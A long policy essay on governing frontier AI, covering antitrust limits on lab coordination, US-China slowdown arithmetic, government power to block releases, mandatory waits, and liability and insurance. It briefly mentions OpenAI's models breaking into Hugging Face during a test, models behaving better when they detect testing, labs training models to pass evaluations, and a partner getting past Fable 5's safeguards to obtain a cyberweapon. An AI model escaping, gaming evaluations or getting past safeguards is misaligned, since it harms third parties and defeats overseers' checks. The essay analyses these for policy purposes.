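On 18 September, six days after the essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. That will be difficult to prove, because courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and four executives can hold the same opinion without having made one. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, and it is hard to see what they could have lost in six days. But even a weak lawsuit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less about each other's pace. If executives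 are afraid to state the conditions on which they would slow down, labs can't coordinate through conditional promises.

### The case against an exemption

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer their own way to structure safety talks in the meantime. An exemption would be valuable to the companies for reasons unrelated to safety, because labs that are allowed to discuss when to release their models can easily end up discussing prices or how to keep a cheaper competitor out.

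An agreement among companies could also delay safeguards. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of having agreed, since the 1950s, not to compete in developing equipment to reduce smog. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation for the public good. The government argued that it delayed cleaner cars because no company had to fear that a rival would install the equipment first. The companies settled without admitting the charge. An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way if the labs promised each other that nobody would introduce an expensive safeguard before the rest, because that would stop them from competing to be safer as well as from competing to cut corners.

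A waiver could guard against this by covering only certain subjects, such as the pace of training, and by requiring officials to attend the talks and publish the results. It could also expire after a year or two.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in November. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Justice Department can tell a company that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but customers can still sue. The September plaintiffs are customers, so guidance alone would leave the labs exposed to the kind of case they already face.

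Congress has sometimes reduced antitrust penalties without granting full immunity. Companies that register a joint research project with the government can still lose an antitrust case, but they then owe their customers only the actual loss instead of three times that amount. A similar rule for safety standards would reduce the labs' risk without permitting everything they might call safety. The simplest legal way for the labs to get a real limit on speed is to ask for a law together. They would then be obeying the government, so they would need no agreement with each other.

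### The rival outside the agreement

An American law or agreement still wouldn't bind Chinese companies. In the passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei accepts that the democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian regimes, mainly China's. If they slow by more, he writes, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

That limit is strict. Suppose, for example, that American labs are six months ahead and both sides normally make one month's progress each month.

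| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until China draws level | Extra time gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 6 | 6 months |
| Half | Normal | 12 | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | Normal | 24 | 6 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 | 12 months |

In the first three rows, the extra time is six months, the size of the lead. A milder slowdown spreads those six months over a longer period but doesn't add to them. If Amodei wants an extra year or two, American labs need a lead of a year or two, or China has to slow down as well. The last row shows why he pairs pacing with export controls on chips. If a chip shortage holds China to three-quarters of its normal pace, the same lead gives twice as much extra time.

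The table is too pessimistic if Chinese labs make much of their progress by learning from American models, because they would then slow down when the Americans did. But American companies would surely refuse to let their lead shrink to nothing, so the table is too optimistic in that respect. A government that wanted to keep a lead of at least three months, for example, could give up only half of a six-month lead.

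The alternative is an agreement with China, and ABC News reports that Amodei set out several levels of ambition for one. He thought the most feasible was a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other.

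This order makes sense in terms of the game. Neither government gains much when its companies help strangers make a biological weapon, so both give up little by banning it. Under a speed limit, each side must give up something it wants and trust the other to do the same. Compliance is also harder to check than it was with missiles, because inspectors could count many of those in their silos, while a training run happens in a building that may look like any other data centre.

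Berkowitz's claim in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt soon became harder to maintain. Later that month, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed them. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), when Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

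Like the executives' messages of 12 September, these statements are evidence that the other side would prefer not to race, but they set no limit that anyone could check. A hotline is more concrete, since one government could use it to report an accident in its country before the other heard rumours. But it works only if the country that had the accident calls, and it would not show how fast either side is training its models. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a new public campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down, so the two governments may at least hear this larger request from their own citizens.

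China also has a reason to refuse that the American labs don't have. In the version of the game where mutual care leaves Birch stuck in second place, Birch prefers to race even if Alder's promise is perfectly credible. A country that is behind may see a speed limit the same way. Export controls lengthen the lead that gives American labs time to slow down, but they worsen this problem by making second place look permanent. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for a limit it could verify, but Amodei proposes to keep them while seeking China's cooperation.

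## What happens when a government can block a release?

Under California's SB 53, a company can launch a model first and argue with the state afterwards. If a government had to approve the model, the company would have to win that argument before it could sell it. This matters most for a model in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, where nobody can show that it is safe or that it is dangerous, because the company can sell such a model under SB 53 but would have to wait under an approval rule.

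Requiring approval also makes evidence of safety worth money. Suppose Alder's new model will earn $20 million a day, and Alder could satisfy the regulator 30 days sooner by spending $200 million on better tests. The extra 30 days of sales would bring in $600 million, so Alder pays for the tests.

Birch has to pass the government's test too. In the race game, a lab that goes fast alone earns 9, but if no lab can sell a model that hasn't passed, skipping safeguards no longer gets a lab to market first. Alder's customers also can't switch to a better model from Birch while they wait, so Alder loses less from a shared delay than from one it imposes on itself.

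All this depends on how well the test measures safety. A lab with $20 million a day at stake has a strong reason to train its model to pass, whether or not that makes the model safer.

### Aircraft and medicines

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. He also compared the models to cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed badly.

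The comparison is weakest on testing. An aircraft maker has to show that the wings can bear one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and engineers know what breaks a wing. Nobody knows the equivalent load for an AI model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

AI models also differ from aircraft because an unreleased model can do harm, while an unapproved aircraft in its hangar is fairly harmless. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent it.

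Drug approval is too slow to be a good guide for AI releases, because a model may be obsolete within months. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and in the same essay he asks for faster approval of drugs that AI helps discover. He accepts that the comparison with aircraft may not last either, because later systems could be more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules.

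### Eighteen days in June

The United States came close to testing such a power that same month. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the scheme's parts: a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, up to 30 days of government access before release, and "trusted partners" who could use a model early.

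Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The firm reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

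*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of why this happened. David Sacks says that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the partner had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

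If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a request and within hours obeyed an order on the same subject. A stoppage also costs far more than a fine. Kahn puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at more than $11.5 billion. If the withdrawal cost the company even 1 percent of its revenue over 18 days, it lost about $23 million, about 23 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that Fable 5 returned after those 18 days. By then OpenAI had changed its plans without receiving any such order. It had shown officials its GPT-5.6 models in advance and, at their request, replaced the open launch planned for 26 June with a preview for a small group of partners. It also gave the government the partners' names. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).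 The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing who got early access to their most powerful models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes administration officials then going further and taking over that choice. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases.

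### Licensing without published rules

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration finished its framework in August but didn't publish it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Conner's longer article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its cooperation was hardly voluntary. The Center for American Progress leans left, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

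The legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein finds it plausible that export law covers a model's weights. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, and export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, so Anthropic might have had a good case in court. However, a lawsuit could take a year, and a lab would lose sales during that time even if it won. Officials can therefore get what they want with a weak legal claim.

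Secrecy also weakens companies' incentive to meet the standard, which is what makes requiring approval attractive. Alder can spend $200 million on meeting a published standard, but if it doesn't know the standard, it may do better to spend the money on good relations with officials.

Those officials may have other motives. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Conner imagines a president giving one party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a company's model while approving one from a rival his family has invested in. In the race game, if the government stops Alder and lets Birch through, Alder earns 1 and Birch earns 9. That would be worse for Alder than having no rule, and Alder can't respond by speeding up.

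Conner still wants the government to be able to restrict a model temporarily. Under his proposal, the government would have to disclose its reasons, the company could challenge the decision in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Amodei's June essay also asked for protection against favouritism. These safeguards would make open abuse harder, though a lab that needs approval several times a year may still hesitate to sue the people who grant it.

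### Who would decide, and on what test?

Under Amodei's June proposal, outside evaluators would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model or reverse its release. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days earlier, under which evaluators could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

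In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, and the bill would override some state laws.

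Two of the five principles in Amodei's November essay go beyond deciding whether a finished model is fit to sell. One is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the other is a slower pace of frontier AI development.

Three bills in Congress would also let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who decides? | On what test? | Does it reach internal use or speed? |
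|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Government, after outside testing | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Aimed at release |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Commerce Department | Imminent risk of over $1bn in damage or over 50 casualties | Covers release or use |
| Amodei, November | Governments, working with industry | Only an outline so far | Both |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in the Commerce Department, using independent evaluators | No binding federal safety standard | No direct limit on speed |
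| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department, using independent evaluators | Every advanced model needs approval | Approval covers release; no direct limit on speed |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Secretary, using government evaluators inside the labs | Standards set by the government | Both |

Rules that let a government block a model can have opposite effects when the model is in the grey zone. Under the MONITOR Act, a company can't release a model without approval, so a model whose risk is in doubt stays off the market. Anthropic's draft allows the release unless the government establishes an imminent risk. The model that led Anthropic to switch on its ASL-3 protections in 2025 was in the grey zone, and Anthropic would probably have been free to sell it under its own draft.

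In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic replied that the draft contained the policies it had been advocating since June. A company that had lost two models to a surprise order would naturally want a narrow test for blocking releases. Such a test does protect labs from arbitrary officials, but it would also protect them when officials were right to worry.

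The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control over development. Its regulator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much the company puts into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the government ban fully automated AI research.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, those 18 months could bring as much progress as three years used to.

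None of these bills was law by 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. The FRONTIER Act had lost formal Republican support. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original in July, when its aims included sparing companies a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He had not signed on to the revised version from Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Like the other two bills, her version leaves stronger state laws in place.

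Eleven AI bills cleared House committees during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

In the meantime, the six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could still launch a model after a bad audit.

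### Does a compulsory wait make models safer?

A government could impose a fixed delay instead of judging each model. Amodei wants a law that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Suppose Alder needs 120 days to build its next model with the help of its newest one, and would work half as fast with the previous one. It can keep working with the older model during the wait, so a 14-day wait delays the next model by only seven days, a 60-day wait by 30 and a 90-day wait by 45. The more the new model speeds up the lab's research compared with the old one, the longer the rule delays the next model.

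Economists usually worry that companies will work around a deadline or delay. In a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) claims that a fixed wait before release would make AI models worse. In Qi's model, two labs improve their products over time, but the first to release wins a larger share of the market, so both release too early. A minimum standard corrects this because neither lab can get ahead by selling an unfinished product. Under a fixed wait, Qi argues, each lab has to freeze its product until release, so it submits the product earlier to reach the market on the same day as before.

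That last step doesn't follow from Qi's equations. If both labs must wait two months, the wait reduces the value of submitting today and of submitting next month by the same proportion. So the labs would submit their models when they would otherwise have released them, and customers would get the same models two months later.

Qi's case for minimum standards is sound within the model, but the model assumes that a better product is always safer. Governments are considering these rules because more capable AI can be more dangerous. A standard also needs a reliable test, and Qi concedes that a standard nobody can define precisely may only add another delay.

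### Queues, rivals and expertise

Sacks predicts that models would queue for approval and that America would fall behind China. The queue is manageable if the regulator has a deadline and enough staff. The government could have tested Mythos Preview for 30 days without delaying the announcement, during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff were using it. A lab can also keep training its next model during a review, so a late release doesn't slow its research by the same amount.

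Sacks also expects China not to adopt similar constraints. But Qi notes that since August 2023, generative AI services in China have had to pass a security assessment before launch. China's system shows that a country can require approval and still compete in AI, but it is a poor model for anyone worried about political misuse because, as the James Madison Institute points out, the government also controls what the products may output.

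An approval requirement could protect the leading labs more than a disclosure rule does, because it can exclude from the market a large rival that is trying to catch up. But if approval depends on a test for dangerous abilities, the most capable models should have the most trouble passing. A test that mainly required expensive paperwork would favour the leaders.

The government can order Anthropic to switch off a model that runs on computers the company controls, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A cautious regulator would therefore demand more evidence before allowing an open release, and some open developers might never be able to provide it.

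Officials may not know enough to judge the evidence. According to Cato's account of the June order, the evidence was verbal and there was no reported evaluation by experts. Private evaluators could supply the expertise, but aviation shows the danger of relying on the industry for it. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded it. The SAFE AI Act would have government employees do the testing, and they would have to be skilled enough to challenge lab engineers who earn far more.

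### Models the company never sells

Requiring approval before release gives companies more reason to keep a model internal, a temptation that one reader of Greenblatt's proposal had feared. If only sales need approval, Alder can use a new model for its own research immediately, while its customers wait. Such a rule might never have applied to Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release.

In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for more scrutiny of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. The SAFE AI Act would require tests at both points. This would close the gap but make delays more disruptive, because staff could no longer use a model while the government tested it. It could also hinder safety work. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed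 out that some of them might have been the researchers needed to fix the fault.

Product launches are public, but a regulator can't tell when a company's engineers start using a new model unless it has someone inside the lab. A rule on internal use would therefore be very hard to enforce without the embedded evaluators that the SAFE AI Act also requires.

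## Would making companies pay for harm change their choices?

Liability law lets a company choose its own safeguards but makes it pay for any damage its models do. This gives the company a reason to be careful from the day its engineers start using a new model, even if no regulator knows the model is in use.

Suppose Alder, the invented lab, is about to use a model that will cause an expected $80 million of damage to other people, and $30 million of monitoring would prevent it. If Alder doesn't have to pay for the damage, it saves $30 million by doing nothing. If it has to pay for all of it, it buys the monitoring, or a $10 million filter if its engineers know of one that works as well. A regulator who had ordered monitoring would have missed the cheaper filter. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) uses reasons like this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* to reject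 the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

### Who has to prove what

Under negligence, a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, so Hugging Face could recover its losses from the July break-in if it showed that OpenAI had tested its models carelessly. Under strict liability, the company pays no matter how careful it was, so Hugging Face would only have to show that the models caused the loss. Punitive damages are added to punish very bad conduct, such as running the test after engineers had warned that the models could get out.

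American courts apply strict liability to uncommon activities that are dangerous even when people do them carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and would add frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would apply strict liability to frontier AI for catastrophic harm.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because a developer receives only some of the benefit its model creates. Suppose a model that finds software flaws earns Alder $1 billion, saves other companies $3 billion and helps criminals do $2 billion of damage. The world is better off with the model, but under strict liability Alder would lose $1 billion by releasing it. A court deciding whether the release was negligent can count the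 $3 billion that other companies saved.

### A bill larger than the company

Suppose a lab worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the lab can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm | Expected payment | Expected harm nobody pays for |
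|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $1bn | $1bn | $0 |
| $500bn | $5bn | $5bn | $0 |
| $1tn | $10bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| $5tn | $50bn | $5bn | $45bn |

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this gap in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. The lab in the third row would not spend $6 billion to remove a $10 billion risk. It also gains nothing from a safeguard that would reduce the damage from a disaster from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

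The law may add even less than $5 billion to the lab's incentive. Most of a lab's value is profit that investors expect it to make, and a disaster could destroy much of that value before any court ruled. If $400 billion vanished because customers left and governments intervened, liability would take only the last $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share listing valued it at $1.3 trillion, but a court couldn't collect that much from a company whose shares had just collapsed.

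The problem is worse for a smaller lab. In the first version of the race game, a lab earned an extra $3 billion by going fast while its rival was careful. If going fast adds a 1 percent chance of disaster, being careful pays only if the lab would lose more than $300 billion in the disaster. A leader worth $500 billion might therefore slow down, but a challenger worth $100 billion would not, because it doesn't have that much to lose.

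### Would negligence work better?

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a company near bankruptcy a better incentive than strict liability does, because under negligence a careful company may not have to pay. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three sets of safeguards. The last two columns add the cost of the safeguards to the developer's expected payment. In the negligence column, courts treat the advanced safeguards as reasonable care.

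| Safeguards | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $0.2bn | $205m | $200m |

The developer buys the basic safeguards under strict liability and the advanced ones under negligence, which supports Ramakrishnan. But he also expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive safeguards, and by his own numbers it doesn't. Even if only the comprehensive safeguards protected the developer from being sued, it would choose the basic ones and accept the risk of a lawsuit, for a total cost of $60 million. Moving from advanced to comprehensive safeguards would have cost $150 million and benefited the public by $800 million.

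Weil objects to negligence because nobody may know how to prevent some kinds of dangerous behaviour, so a court couldn't name a precaution the company had neglected. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that releasing the model was itself careless. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. His reply seems right for harm to a chatbot's user, which juries readily understand, but no court has yet had to decide whether training a frontier model was careless in itself.

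### Charging for the near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting, before a catastrophe, the damages a company couldn't pay after one. When a company causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk it took.

Suppose Alder, a company worth $500 billion, runs a 1 percent risk each year of a $1 trillion disaster and a 20 percent risk of a related accident that costs someone $100 million. The disaster would do $500 billion more harm than Alder could pay for, and 1 percent of that is an expected $5 billion a year. A court can cover this gap by adding $25 billion to the damages for each small accident, since 20 percent of $25 billion is $5 billion. Alder can pay that, so it now has a reason to prevent the whole risk, including the harm it could not pay for.

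But $25 billion is 250 times the victim's loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that the constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the loss, and nine times would be only $900 million. In 1993 the Court had upheld an award 526 times the loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions, so judges can consider harm that nearly happened. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants these awards even against companies that hadn't. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that his proposal may violate the constitutional right to due process and would send companies a very noisy signal about what to fix.

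Awards would be unpredictable because they depend on estimates of the chance of disaster. If the jury put that chance at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the award would fall from $25 billion to $2.5 billion. Experts disagree widely about such risks, so each side could easily find one to support its estimate. A legislature could make awards more predictable by setting a formula in advance, but that wouldn't make the estimates any better.

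A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, Alder could avoid most lawsuits by stopping its agents from touching bank accounts, without making the agents any less likely to escape. Weil conceded this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk. That is the right measure, but the jury would have to estimate it too.

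The Hugging Face break-in suits Weil's proposal unusually well, because Amodei thought a similar swarm of agents could do far more damage. Even in this case, a jury would have to decide how close the break-in came to causing that much damage.

### Insurers as inspectors

Suppose a law makes Alder insure the first $20 billion of any damage. If the insurer sees a 1 percent chance of paying in full each year, it has to charge at least $200 million a year. If better containment halves that chance, the premium can fall to $100 million, and Alder sees the saving in next year's budget. The insurer, which unlike an auditor has its own money at stake, can also demand tests, send inspectors or refuse to cover a reckless company.

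Alder wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover losses it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Insurance also creates moral hazard, since Alder may take less care once an insurer will pay for the harm.

Insurance requirements have worked in at least one dangerous industry. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to avoid clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. But insurers can learn from thousands of oil wells, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from.

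In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when an insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. He concludes that they do so only when something already makes companies too careless and the insurer is willing and able to correct it. Insurers can help most when a rare, large accident hurts outsiders, and can add little when the victims are customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

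Trout thinks frontier AI meets the first condition. The labs may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for customers, and an accident at one would damage the reputation of all. But he doesn't expect the insurance market to meet the second condition by itself, because insurers competing for business may charge too little and ask too few questions. He wants lawmakers to encourage a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that covers only catastrophic risks. He would also forbid a lab to meet the insurance requirement with an insurer it alone owns, since it would then be paying premiums to itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't finance this research.

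*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that AI developers, like nuclear reactor operators, should be strictly liable up to a limit and have to carry insurance. American reactor owners also share a fund, so each pays if another has a serious accident. A similar fund for AI developers would give Anthropic a financial reason to ask about OpenAI's monitoring. But the limit brings back part of the judgment-proof problem. An insurer that owes at most $20 billion still wants to prevent any accident that large, but has no reason to care whether the damage is $20 billion or $2 trillion.

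Insurers would mostly be guessing at the premium at first, so insurance may be more useful for putting a well-funded inspector inside each lab than for pricing risk correctly. If their estimates of the risk are high enough, insurers may refuse to sell at all. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that uncertainty about American lawsuits in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others unable to afford or even find insurance.

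### What lawsuits have changed so far

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In 2025 the court allowed her to proceed with her claim that the chatbot was a defective product, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. That August, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed.

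Both companies changed their products after the families sued, but they were under other pressure too.

| Company | Lawsuit | Later change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia, October 2024 | Helpline messages and stricter settings for minors, announced the same month | Press coverage |
| Character.AI | Several more families, 2024–25 | No open-ended chats for under-18s, from November 2025 | A federal inquiry and a new California law |
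| OpenAI | Raine, August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | A federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |

Character.AI attributed its ban on open-ended chats for minors to news reports and regulators' questions. Three weeks before the Raine suit, OpenAI said it was working on ways to detect users in distress, but it announced parental controls only after the suit. The suits probably sped up these changes, partly by producing the news that regulators and senators reacted to. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found bad publicity from a lawsuit deterred companies more than the money they had to pay.

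Garcia had also sued Google. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with her and other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Ball notes that nearly all such cases end in settlement or dismissal, which leaves other companies with few precedents for judging what the law requires.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company that month over alleged harm to minors. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive.

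A family in one of these cases often has the saved conversations, and the company can afford to pay, but people harmed by a biological weapon might never learn which model helped make it. The suits are fair evidence that liability can make chatbots safer for their users, but little evidence of whether it can prevent catastrophes.

### The law in force and the law proposed

California has had two relevant laws since January 2026. One prevents a company sued over harm from AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. The other lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation if they are injured because a companion chatbot's operator broke the state's safety rules.

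In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This would fit a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, but it seems less suited to cases where a customer deliberately uses a model to build a weapon. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act would instead help users by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

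The EU, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules since then.

### What a company would rather not know

Under liability, a company can benefit from keeping its safety promises, because it can show a jury that it ran the tests it had announced. But a test that finds a fault also proves that the company knew about it, which can discourage testing. Ramakrishnan considers this one of liability's worst effects, since society depends on the labs to discover what their models can do.

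Suppose Alder suspects that a filter is weak. Testing it costs $1 million, and there is a 10 percent chance that the weakness will hurt someone. A jury would award $200 million if Alder hadn't known, and $1 billion if it had known and done nothing.

| What Alder does | Expected cost if the repair costs $150m | Expected cost if the repair costs $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $20m | $20m |
| Tests, finds the fault, leaves it | $101m | $101m |
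| Tests, finds the fault, repairs it | $151m | $11m |

Liability encourages Alder to look for faults that are cheap to repair and discourages it from looking for expensive ones, including those that might call for a long pause. A cautious lawyer would advise against a document like Anthropic's long August report, which lists weaknesses in the company's own argument.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues the opposite, that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. Both claims can be true, because a record helps a company that fixed what it found and hurts one that didn't. Strict liability would reduce the problem, since Alder would owe the $200 million whether or not it had been careless, but knowing about the fault could still expose it to punitive damages. Lawmakers can do more by requiring the test or having an outsider run it. Ramakrishnan reaches a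 similar conclusion. He defends negligence liability but still thinks regulation that applies before any harm occurs is urgently needed.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces a company's liability if it meets a stated standard. Ball proposes that government-supervised private bodies certify labs that volunteer, and that certification protect those labs from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would offer developers protection in return for disclosure. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would stay responsible for how they use AI.

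Supporters can point out that a safe harbour gives companies a reason to accept inspection and lets them know in advance what the law requires. It also gives a company that could not pay damages an immediate benefit from being careful. A lab that fears hundreds of ordinary lawsuits may accept strict tests for catastrophic risks in exchange for protection from those lawsuits.

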